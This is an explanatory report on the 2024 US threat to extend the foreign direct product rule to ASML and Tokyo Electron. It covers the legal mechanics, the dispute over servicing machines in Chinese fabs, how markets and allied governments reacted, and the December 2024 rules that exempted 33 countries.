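# The 2024 US threat to apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron

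## What is the foreign direct product rule, and how can it reach Dutch and Japanese machines?

The foreign direct product rule (FDP rule) extends US export controls to items made abroad with certain US technology, software or tools. There are several such rules, each covering particular goods and buyers. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, according to Quartz, that the Biden administration was considering using the rule against two makers of chipmaking equipment, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, unless their governments tightened their own controls on China. The rule could apply to a machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands to Shanghai, even if it never enters the United States.

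### The two companies and their machines

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and an older family uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese chip factory (fab), so immersion DUV is the best lithography Chinese fabs have been able to buy.

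Tokyo Electron makes machines for the steps before and after the printing. They coat the wafer with light-sensitive resist and develop it after exposure, lay down thin films, etch material away and clean the surface. Advanced chips depend on this work as much as on the printing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export regulations, notes in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the smallest metal layers, which deposition tools build, now limit how well transistors perform. It adds that debris in the nanometre range can short-circuit an advanced chip.

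China was ASML's second-largest market in 2023, up from third in the previous two years, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In the second quarter of 2024, it accounted for nearly half of ASML's revenue. But the Chinese outlet Caijing estimated in November 2023 that China had fewer than five ASML systems as advanced as the NXT:2000i, a late immersion model, and fewer than 80 of the older NXT:1980Di, as reported in Asia Times' *US pushes ASML to deny maintenance in China* (2024).

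A fab still depends on the seller after buying such a machine. Lithography systems need constant maintenance, and eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* points out that fab equipment has to run day and night, so any stoppage cuts output. Suppliers typically keep staff at the customer's site to help operate the equipment. A supplier's government can therefore put pressure on a fab long after the sale by restricting servicing, meaning maintenance, repair, spare parts and software updates for installed machines.

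### Two routes to a machine built abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. They apply to items that are "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include everything physically in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items that contain enough controlled US content or were made with specified US technology or tools. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if the regulations require one for that item, destination and customer.

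Under the content route, called the de minimis rule, a foreign-made machine going to China or most other destinations stays outside US law if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, an exporter can generally leave out of the calculation any US parts that would need no licence if they went to the same destination on their own.

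Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $60 million and contains $20 million of US parts, of which $12 million would need a licence for China. The controlled share is 20%, so the machine is not subject to the EAR by this route. If the US government then adds another $6 million of those parts to its control list, the share rises to 30% and the machine becomes subject to the EAR, even though the machine itself has not changed. A manufacturer can lower the share by replacing US parts with foreign ones. Companies commenting on the 2022 US controls warned BIS about this "design out" of American components.

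An FDP rule sets no minimum percentage of US content. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, divides the FDP test into the product, the inputs used to make it, and the destination or user. The input test can be met in two ways. The item may be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a direct product. The regulations define a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One qualifying tool in the plant can therefore be enough, and the finished item may contain nothing American. *Out of Control* describes this as a principle of contamination and argues that it hardly limits the rule, so the limits come mostly from the product and destination or user tests.

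A single chip shows how far this can go. Take a machine built in Japan entirely from Japanese parts, except for one small controller chip from a fab in Taiwan, and suppose that fab etches its wafers with a tool designed using US technology:

1. The etching tool is a direct product of US technology, and the fab cannot make chips without it.
2. The chip comes out of a plant with a qualifying major component, so an FDP rule can cover the chip.
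3. If the rule is drafted to cover equipment that contains such a chip, it covers the whole machine.

This machine has no US content to count under the de minimis rule, because the chip is Taiwanese. If the chip had come from Texas and cost $5, it would have made up about a ten-millionth of the value of a $60 million machine. That would be far too little to meet a 25% threshold, but with a threshold of zero it would be enough to bring the machine under US rules if the chip were of a controlled type.

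The third step was still hypothetical in mid-2024, because no FDP rule for chipmaking equipment existed yet. BIS put the "contains" wording into two such rules that December. In the preamble to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency cited supply-chain data to support a presumption that any integrated circuit has been processed by at least one qualifying US tool. Modern chipmaking equipment contains integrated circuits, so a rule with this wording can reach practically every machine on the market. Whether it does depends on which products, destinations and exemptions BIS lists.

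### From Huawei to lithography

The first FDP rule dates from 1959, and for six decades the US government applied such rules to military goods and satellites without much controversy. That changed with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. According to *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019 and added 46 more that August. The list names foreign organisations that can receive items subject to the EAR only under licence. But chips made in Asia to Huawei's designs were usually not subject to the EAR, even when the fab relied on American equipment.

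In May 2020 BIS amended the FDP rule to cover chips of this kind. In August it widened the rule again to cover any transaction involving a listed Huawei company and foreign-made items destined for anything Huawei produced, bought or ordered. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) gives the aim as restricting foreign-made chips to the same degree as comparable US ones. The Huawei version still specified the US technology behind the product and the identity of the buyer, but it no longer tested what the product was, so it could cover quite ordinary products.

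The US enforced the FDP rule against Seagate, a hard disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, for selling drives to Huawei. Seagate had coated the disks with machines in Singapore. It had been free to send the machines there, and the drives were everyday goods outside the specific control lists. But the machines were direct products of controlled US technology, so selling the drives to Huawei broke the rule. This precedent mattered for ASML and Tokyo Electron because it showed that Washington would enforce the rule against a foreign-incorporated company over goods made in Asia.

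On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the method from one company to a field of technology. It created two new FDP rules, one for advanced computing chips and one for supercomputers, and enlarged an existing one for companies on the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the same package restricted US chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. The package contained no FDP rule for equipment, so a Chinese fab that could no longer buy an American etching tool could still try to buy a Japanese one. The US relied on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to close that gap themselves.

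Japan and the Netherlands imposed some export controls of their own. Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. The Dutch government stopped granting licences to ship ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models to China from 1 January 2024. It did not yet control the next model down, the NXT:1980.

BIS used the de minimis rule to reach that machine in October 2023. It set the threshold at zero for immersion scanners with an overlay error (the misalignment between one printed layer and the next) above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer meant to use them to develop or produce advanced chips. Any controlled US content then brought the scanner under US law. The provision did not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported had the equipment on its own control list, because BIS wrote that it had no need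 to impose additional controls. Japan already qualified for this exception, but the Netherlands did not until 9 September 2024, so for most of a year the provision applied to ASML but not to its Japanese competitors.

*Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, says that BIS introduced the zero threshold to force the Dutch to align on DUV machines. The trade publication Bits&Chips similarly reports that the United States acted alone and stopped ASML from selling the NXT:1980 to a limited number of Chinese companies because the Dutch government had apparently not yielded to diplomatic pressure. The exception's design supports this reading, since a government could free its exporter from the US restriction by adopting an equivalent one.

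### The servicing gap in mid-2024

By the summer of 2024 all three countries restricted some new sales of advanced equipment to China, though their lists only partly overlapped. Their rules on servicing differed much more. The US package of October 2022 included a rule that forbids "US persons" to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence, wherever the machines were made. ASML's US managers told staff that the ban covered US citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. They ordered US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customers in China until the company had worked out which fabs were affected. The South China Morning Post reported that the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew US engineers from Chinese clients, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory.

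No ally placed a similar restriction on its own nationals, and Dutch and Japanese engineers continued to do work that the US rule restricted for Americans. One commenter on the 2022 rules complained to BIS that other governments had issued no similar warning to their nationals. In response, BIS loosened its controls in October 2023 so that they would not unduly hinder Americans from working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries.

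Alan Estevez, then head of export controls at the Commerce Department, said publicly on 27 March 2024 that Washington wanted allies to stop their companies from servicing "key components". Reuters reported, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, that Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict servicing of tools that Chinese customers had already bought. ASML's top immersion machines were a partial exception, because the company serviced them and supplied spare parts under licences that ran to the end of 2024, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*. Estevez's request would have exempted parts that Chinese firms could repair themselves.

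Rhodium Group calls disrupting servicing a core priority of US negotiators. According to the firm, the US was betting that without foreign help to keep complex tools running, the share of usable chips from China's advanced fabs would fall to critically low levels. In April 2026, *The Lithography Loophole*, by Fedasiuk and Torres, still recommended restricting ASML's servicing of immersion machines in China.

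US law is weakest where foreign engineers service machines. Rhodium Group observes that BIS cannot impose a "foreign persons" rule to match the one for US persons, and so uses the FDP and de minimis rules to create similar effects. Both rules apply to items, such as a replacement circuit board, a software update or a technical file sent to an engineer in Shanghai. BIS can require a licence for these if they come from the US, contain enough US content or were made with certain US technology. The labour of a Dutch engineer who tightens, cleans and recalibrates a machine is not an item, so neither rule covers it. BIS can prohibit activities by foreign persons through orders, such as an order denying export privileges, but these are a clumsy way to regulate thousands of routine service visits. A foreign engineer can also violate the EAR by knowingly servicing a machine that somebody exported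 in breach of them, but this does little to restrict servicing of the many machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold lawfully.

How much the limit matters depends on the job. If a repair needs a new electronic module, BIS may be able to control the module. The agency wrote its 2022 supercomputer FDP rule with such work in mind, expressly covering foreign-made items for use in maintaining, repairing or refurbishing a supercomputer in China. If a visit needs only a technician's skills and parts with no qualifying US link, it is up to the Dutch or Japanese government to regulate it. When reporters asked Estevez in March 2024 whether those governments had the legal power to do so, he replied that their legal authorities, and what Washington could enforce on companies, were among the things still under discussion (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

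## What did Washington threaten in July 2024, and how did markets and allies respond?

Bloomberg reported the threat on 17 July 2024, when it was still the evening of 16 July in Washington. People familiar with the discussions said the US was considering the most severe trade restrictions available if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology, according to The Daily Star's *US considers China chip crackdown*. US officials told Tokyo and The Hague that the foreign direct product rule was increasingly likely to be applied if they did not tighten their own controls, according to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*.

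Washington had asked for tighter limits before it made the threat. In March a person familiar with the talks complained to Bloomberg that the Dutch government was somewhat lax in approving the licences ASML needed to service restricted machines in China. Washington wanted it to be stricter, according to the South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*. In June Bloomberg reported that Alan Estevez would visit the Netherlands and Japan to ask for more limits on what ASML and Tokyo Electron did in China. He also wanted to hold back Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. Van Gerven (2024) wrote for Bits&Chips that the July story focused on toolmakers that kept servicing equipment in certain advanced Chinese fabs.

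*China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) describes two parallel sets of talks under way by early September. In one, Washington wanted the allies to align fully with the US controls of October 2022, above all by limiting repairs of restricted machines already in China. In the other, it wanted them to match new US measures on high-bandwidth memory, additional tools and particular Chinese companies. The draft of those new measures exempted allies. The threat to use the FDP rule mainly concerned the separate demand about repairs.

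All of Bloomberg's information about the threat came from people it did not name. ASML declined to comment, and Tokyo Electron said it was not in a position to comment on "geopolitical issues". CNBC asked the State Department, BIS and the US Trade Representative about the story, but *Global chip stocks from Nvidia to ASML fall on geopolitics, Trump comments* (Kharpal, 2024) included no reply from them. The nearest thing to a confirmation came in September, when an unnamed senior administration official told Leonard and colleagues that the US would prefer a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the FDP rule. In January 2025, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, confirmed that there had been US pressure, though not this particular threat, when he said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" in an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export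 Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

### What the American toolmakers wanted

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had also been lobbying Washington, complaining that the existing controls hurt them without doing enough to hold China back, since foreign competitors could still serve customers that were closed to American firms. But they opposed using the FDP rule to close the gap. They argued that it could make allies stop cooperating and give companies around the world a reason to remove US technology from their supply chains, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. planning 'draconian' sanctions against China's semiconductor industry*.

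The American toolmakers instead proposed widening the criteria for the Unverified List. BIS puts foreign companies on this list when officials cannot confirm, by checking how a product is used, that the recipient is legitimate and reliable. Wider criteria would signal to allies that their companies might need extra licences if they kept servicing Chinese customers that American firms had to avoid. This was still a threat to ASML and Tokyo Electron, but a milder one than the foreign direct product rule, because the list concerns items already subject to the EAR and would not have brought the companies' own machines under US law.

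Two California Democrats, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), supported the industry in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. They argued that the allies' export controls had done little to restrict allied companies, and repeated KLA's claim that Tokyo Electron had captured the world market for an EUV inspection technology that KLA once dominated. They objected to another round of unilateral US controls but urged the administration to use every form of leverage to win the allies' cooperation. If necessary, they would support tariffs on allied countries' chipmaking tools that competed directly with American ones. The lobbying therefore added to the pressure on The Hague and Tokyo, even as the companies argued against the FDP rule.

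By late November, the toolmakers had won part of what they wanted. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 100 planned additions to the Entity List would focus on Chinese equipment makers, which compete with Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, rather than on the fabs that buy from those three companies.

### The sell-off of 17 July and the rebound of 31 July

ASML's shares closed almost 11% lower in Amsterdam on 17 July, their biggest fall since March 2020. The company lost almost €43 billion in value, according to AFP's *ASML shares dive amid China jitters* (2024), or about seven times its sales for the previous quarter. Tokyo Electron closed nearly 7.5% lower in Tokyo. In New York, a closely watched index of semiconductor shares closed almost 7% lower, its biggest slide since 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *High-Flying Chipmakers See Worst Plunge Since 2020* (2024). McKenna's *Nvidia shares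 tumble over 6% amid geopolitical fears in chip sector* (2024) gives larger falls, 12% for ASML and 11% for Tokyo Electron, but these are based on US prices from that afternoon, hours after the home exchanges had closed.

Two other pieces of news make these numbers harder to interpret. In an interview published the day before, Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, said Taiwan should pay the US for its defence and accused it of taking "about 100 per cent" of America's chip business. On the morning of the 17th, ASML reported its quarterly results and gave a weak sales forecast of €6.7 billion to €7.3 billion for the next quarter.

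The Bloomberg story looks like the main cause of Tokyo Electron's fall. Trump's remarks should have hit the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC hardest, but its shares closed only 2.4% lower in Taipei, while Tokyo Electron lost three times as much. ASML's forecast had little time to affect Tokyo Electron, because the Tokyo session ended at 8 a.m. Amsterdam time.

The American index is a much poorer measure of the threat. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom led its fall, but they design chips, and the rule would have covered chipmaking machines. Investors may have feared tighter limits on these companies' own sales to China, but Nvidia also depended on TSMC, so doubts about Taiwan's defence mattered to it. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker that could benefit from more production in the US, was up almost 7% when McKenna wrote that afternoon. Worries about Taiwan explain that rise better than worries about equipment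 exports.

ASML's fall is the hardest to attribute. Its earnings had beaten expectations, its orders were strong and its full-year outlook had not changed, so the results alone do not explain its shares' largest fall in four years. But investors who disliked the forecast also had reason to sell, and nobody can say how much of the €43 billion loss was due to the forecast and how much to the US threat.

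The news reversed two weeks later, and the shares rose. On 31 July Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Washington was drafting an FDP rule for chipmaking equipment that would exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than 30 other countries. Tokyo Electron closed 7.4% higher, and ASML was up 6.5% in morning trading in Amsterdam, according to the Reuters story carried by RTÉ, *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. Screen Holdings, another Japanese supplier, rose 9%.

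Compounding each company's two moves leaves Tokyo Electron less than 1% down and ASML about 5% down. That fits the idea that ASML's forecast accounted for some of its earlier fall. The comparison is rough because it ignores two weeks of trading between the moves and the ASML figure is not based on a closing price.

The draft described by Reuters would bar equipment exports from many places, including Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, to about half a dozen of China's most advanced fabs. It would also lower the de minimis threshold, so that a single chip containing US technology might be enough to bring equipment under US export controls. About 120 Chinese organisations would join the Entity List. The sources expected publication in August but warned that the terms could change. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported the same exemption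 that day and also described the plans as fluid.

A CNBC article carried by NBC San Diego contrasted the exemption with Bloomberg's earlier story. But the exemption was part of the new measures, and Washington had not dropped its demand on servicing. A month later, the senior official quoted by Leonard and colleagues was still keeping the FDP rule as an option.

### Chinese pressure and Japan's silence

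China pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments in the opposite direction. On 19 July a commerce ministry spokesperson said Beijing hoped that "relevant countries" would resist US economic coercion, according to *US' reported plan to tighten export controls on chips targeting China* (Yin, 2024) in the state-run Global Times. On 31 July a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, made a similar appeal and said containment would only strengthen China's determination to become self-reliant.

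China's warnings to Japan were more pointed in private. People familiar with the matter told Leonard and colleagues that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to critical minerals for making cars. Its opinion carried weight in chip policy because it had invested in TSMC's new site in Kumamoto. China had set a precedent in 2010, when it temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan after a clash in disputed waters. The halt shook Japan's electronics industry.

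US and Japanese officials were working on a strategy to secure enough of these minerals, so Washington was offering Tokyo protection from Chinese retaliation while still threatening to apply the rule itself. Investors reacted less strongly to the report than they had to the news in July, and Tokyo Electron's shares fell by as much as 1.9% during trading on 2 September.

Japan's trade ministry had no immediate comment on the report, so much of Bloomberg's account of the Japanese position came from Americans. Some of Bloomberg's sources said the administration was confident of reaching an agreement by the end of the year. The senior US official claimed that Tokyo had built support for further curbs across its government, and expected that support to survive Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's resignation. The official wanted a deal and so had reason to describe Japan as nearly persuaded. There was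 still no deal in late November.

The Netherlands received warnings too. On 1 September, a Global Times editorial predicted significant losses for ASML if it lost the Chinese market, according to The Next Web's *ASML CEO* (2024). Three days later, the Dutch business daily Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out. Two opposition MPs asked whether the threat had come through official channels, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, replied that the cabinet could not discuss confidential diplomatic talks (*Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)*, 2024).

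### What the Dutch government conceded

On 29 August Bloomberg, again citing anonymous sources, reported that the Dutch government was about to give way on servicing and would let ASML's licences to service its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of the year, as Bits&Chips relayed. Schoof declined to comment on the report the next day, but told Reuters that the talks were good and that the government would weigh ASML's "extremely important" economic interests against other risks. Chinese customers then made up around 20% of the company's order backlog, well below their share of its current sales.

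On 4 September, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a conference in New York that the national security case for US demands was getting harder to make and that the demands had become more economically motivated. He expected more pressure, but also more resistance from the Dutch government.

Two days later the Dutch government tightened its controls. From 7 September exporters needed a Dutch licence to ship two of ASML's older immersion DUV machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, outside the EU. The government would judge applications case by case, and the measure was not an export ban, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Chinese fabs such as SMIC had used machines of this kind to make advanced chips through multipatterning, which involves printing the same wafer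 many times.

Washington had been restricting these two models since October 2023, using the zero de minimis threshold. The Dutch change meant that ASML would apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook (*Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). Its shares were down 1.6% that morning in Amsterdam (Reuters, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, 2024).

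The Dutch government could present the change as a recovery of sovereignty. Dutch MPs had objected when the US regulated ASML's exports directly, and the company had struggled with two sets of licensing requirements. But the government regained control over licensing by agreeing to restrict the exports Washington wanted restricted. The Dutch regulation adopted American wording in its passages on lithography, and it formally covered more than the US measure, which applied only to machines for making advanced chips.

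Klever said the decision was purely about security and denied that the Americans had prompted it: "We decide that ourselves." NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (2024) reports that Dirk Beljaarts, the economics minister and a member of her party, suspected that "other interests" were involved and suggested that the US might be acting partly out of economic self-interest. Klever's account is hard to reconcile with the timing, since the US had published its own updated rules the day before. A later Foreign Ministry statement to Reuters also described the addition of the two machines as a move to coordinate policy with Washington.

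On 10 September the ministry explained that ASML needed a licence to provide spare parts, software updates and specially developed technology for any restricted machine it had already sold in China. These machines now included the 1970i and 1980i, so the government could cut off parts for those two models as well. But the ministry indicated that it was not planning additional servicing curbs, according to Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024).

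Klever answered several sets of questions from members of parliament on 4 October. In *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), she denied that the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. She wrote that the measure applied to every country and was meant to control exports, not to limit them. Laurens Dassen, an MP for the small pro-European party Volt, asked directly whether she planned to let the licences for spare parts lapse. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), she described how the licensing system worked and added that a licence requirement did not mean licences would no longer be granted.

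That answer neither confirmed nor ruled out Bloomberg's report. Klever also refused to discuss individual licences or the content of talks with the US. The government could have given these answers whether it meant to refuse Washington or to quietly turn down ASML's applications. Its licensing decisions would show which, but it does not disclose them.

### An exception for governments that matched US controls

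Washington offered an incentive alongside the threat. On 6 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to the US control list and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country adopts equivalent national controls on one of these items, exporters no longer need to apply for a US licence to send that item there. BIS said several like-minded countries had already announced or introduced such controls and that it expected more to follow.

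The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a table showing which countries qualify for its license exception, and for which items. On 17 September it added Denmark and Finland and changed Japan's entries to match the controls Japan had put in place (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). Japan was therefore aligning with the US on some technologies in the same weeks that it was resisting limits on servicing. The exception offered the same bargain as the October 2023 threshold for immersion machines, but it did not settle the dispute over repairs in Chinese fabs.

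In late November, shortly before the US published its new rules, Fortune reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments had resisted recent American pressure and had not agreed to the toughest restrictions. On 22 November Dassen asked whether the Netherlands would consider using the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets the bloc retaliate against countries that use economic pressure to change its members' policies. Klever replied in December that the Netherlands took its own measures for security reasons and saw no cause to use the instrument (*Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president*, 2024). Using it against Washington would have required the government to argue that it was being coerced, which would have contradicted its account of the September decision.

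## What did the December 2024 rule do to ASML and Tokyo Electron?

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measures whose draft Reuters had described in July. They included two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, both broad enough to cover machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron. But BIS exempted most shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The new rules therefore did not require either company to get a US licence to ship from its home country, though any other licence requirements still applied.

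The package took effect the same day, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the new FDP rules and the related de minimis changes, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

### One rule for destinations, another for buyers

The first rule, which BIS calls the SME FDP rule, covers a list of advanced machines bound for Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China, whoever the buyer is. The list includes EUV lithography machines, the most accurate immersion DUV machines and many specialised etching and deposition tools. It also includes machines that coat wafers with the resist used in EUV lithography, the kind of work Tokyo Electron's equipment does. BIS considers everything on the list to be designed specifically for advanced chips or used only to make them.

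The second rule applies when an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a company marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List is a party to the transaction, or that the equipment will go into something such a company has made, bought or ordered. BIS marked sixteen companies this way. Nine were new to the Entity List and seven, including the chipmaker SMIC, were already on it, according to *米国が一段と強化した対中半導体関連規制（第3弾）を発表（24.12.31施行）* (2025), by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC. Rhodium Group describes them as fabs and research centres connected to Huawei, several SMIC subsidiaries, and a Yangtze Memory subsidiary that is developing high-bandwidth memory.

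For these sixteen buyers, the range of equipment is much wider. It includes fairly ordinary machines that the US had previously controlled only under its anti-terrorism rules, which rarely require a licence for China. It also includes a new control-list category, 3B993, for equipment that is used to make advanced chips but has legitimate uses in making older ones. BIS decided that such equipment did not warrant a licence requirement for the whole of China. It moved the less accurate immersion machines, including ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, into this category, along with some etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools. It also added new items, such as equipment for improving the productivity of DUV machines.

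Both rules apply only to commodities, or physical goods. They can cover spare parts that fit the descriptions on the control list, but not software updates or technical files. Even without the exemption, they would have restricted only part of the servicing that Washington had spent the year trying to stop.

### How a single chip brings a machine under the rules

Both rules add a third way to meet the input test of an FDP rule. A machine on the relevant list is also subject to the EAR if it contains something made in a plant with a qualifying major component, so a single foreign-made chip can be enough to meet the test.

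BIS also defined chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging as well as work on the wafer. A chip that a fab made without any qualifying US tool would therefore still count as produced with one if another company used such a tool to test it.

In practice, the exporter has to show that its machine falls outside the rule. BIS presumes that every chip is made with US tools, and it made that presumption an official warning sign, or "red flag". A company whose listed machine contains a chip must resolve the red flag before shipping, which would mean tracing the manufacturing history of every chip in the machine, including cheap ones bought through distributors.

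The "contains" test counts only components from plants outside the United States, so a chip made in Texas would not meet it. BIS closed this gap by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for equipment that contains a US-origin chip from the electronics, computing or telecoms sections of the control list. Like the two FDP rules, the change has one provision for advanced equipment going to embargoed destinations and another for equipment going to Footnote 5 entities. Rhodium Group calls it "single chip de minimis", but describes it as a test of whether the plant that built the machine contains a US chip, while the regulation requires the chip to be in the machine.

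### Which countries are exempt

The 33 exempt countries are 25 of the 27 EU members, including Germany, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. Exporters whose ultimate parent is Chinese are not exempt, wherever they operate.

BIS explained briefly that governments on the list belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment. This cannot be the whole reason, because South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but is not on the list. BIS also referred only to the power to impose controls, not to whether a government had used it. Germany is on the list even though, according to Rhodium Group, it had so far resisted aligning with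 US controls.

A country outside the 33 can still escape the SME FDP rule by both putting the item on its own control list and applying the same licence review policy as the US. This is a higher standard than BIS used for immersion machines in October 2023, when the exporting country only had to list the equipment. A government that listed a machine but approved most applications to sell it to China would not qualify.

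The Footnote 5 rule offers this route only to members of Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that BIS also uses elsewhere in the EAR. South Korea is in that group, but Malaysia, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not. If Malaysia copied the US controls exactly, its exporters would be exempt from the first rule but still subject to the Footnote 5 rule.

South Korea lost the most between the July draft and the December rule. Reuters reported that the draft would have exempted it alongside Japan and the Netherlands, but the final rule requires Korean companies to get US licences for some sales unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls. The target list also grew, from about half a dozen advanced fabs to sixteen Footnote 5 entities. Neither version exempted Israel, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

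The treatment of Singapore and Malaysia had a lot to do with American toolmakers. Rhodium Group writes that they had set up subsidiaries there, with decision-makers who were not US persons, so they could keep selling restricted equipment to advanced Chinese fabs. An exemption based only on a company's nationality would have let a Dutch or Japanese firm do the same.

### One machine shipped from three countries

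Take a machine that measures how accurately each printed layer lines up with the one beneath it, built to work alongside the equipment that coats and develops the wafer. It belongs to category 3B993. Suppose that it contains ordinary chips, has too little US content to meet the usual 25% test, and is going to a Footnote 5 fab in Shanghai. The chips make it subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a licence depends on how it gets there:

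1. A Dutch company ships it from the Netherlands. The Netherlands is one of the 33 countries and the company has no Chinese parent, so no US licence is needed. The company may still need a Dutch one.
2. The same company's subsidiary ships it from Malaysia. Malaysia is outside Country Group A:5, and for exports from such countries the rule requires a licence for 3B993 equipment even when the parent company comes from one of the 33. The subsidiary has to apply to BIS.
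3. A Korean company ships it from South Korea. South Korea is in Country Group A:5 but not among the 33, so the company needs a US licence unless South Korea has equivalent controls on the machine.

In this example, the licence requirement depends on where the machine is shipped from. The Korean company would need no US licence under this rule if it shipped the machine from a plant in the Netherlands, while the Dutch company would face the same requirement as its Korean competitor if it shipped the machine from South Korea.

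A company's nationality matters more for exports from countries like Malaysia. Korean-owned and American-owned plants there need a licence to send a Footnote 5 entity anything in the wider range of equipment, because neither South Korea nor the United States is among the 33 countries. The requirement for companies from the 33 covers only 3B993 equipment. The wording is ambiguous for a subsidiary headquartered in Malaysia with a Dutch parent, which seems to count both as a company from the 33 and as one from outside them.

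The exemption also stops applying if a machine is transferred within China. The Dutch company's Chinese subsidiary would need a US licence to move the measuring machine from one customer to a Footnote 5 fab. Moving a new machine from a warehouse to the fab that originally ordered it does not count as a transfer.

Under the SME FDP rule, the exemption for advanced equipment depends on where the exporting company is located. A Dutch company in the Netherlands is exempt, but its Malaysian subsidiary is exempt only if Malaysia adopts equivalent controls.

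Exempt machines can also affect BIS's licensing decisions for other suppliers. By default, BIS considers an application under the Footnote 5 rule case by case if a foreign machine that needs no US licence can do the same job. An American company's Malaysian plant could therefore argue that the Shanghai fab will buy from the Netherlands if BIS refuses the licence. BIS can set a stricter policy for individual buyers, and several SMIC entities face a presumption of denial, according to Rhodium Group. Still, the default policy gives Washington another reason to want its allies' controls to match its own.

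BIS expected the whole package to produce only 75 additional licence applications a year. That figure fits a rule that exempts the largest foreign suppliers, though it could also mean that BIS expected other exporters to give up these sales rather than apply.

### What the companies told investors

In its first statement on 2 December, ASML (2024) said it was still assessing the rules but did not expect them to change its long-term forecasts, which it bases on worldwide demand for wafers and not on sales to particular countries. Later that day, according to Fortune (2024), ASML said it expected no direct material effect on its business in 2024 and expected the effect in 2025 to stay within the guidance it had given in October.

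Despite the exemption, ASML said in a statement quoted by Evertiq that its exports of immersion DUV machines to the newly listed Chinese sites could still be affected if the Dutch authorities made a security assessment similar to the American one. The Dutch government said only that it shared US security concerns and was studying the rules, Sterling (2024) reported for Reuters in *ASML not changing guidance after new US crackdown on China chip exports*.

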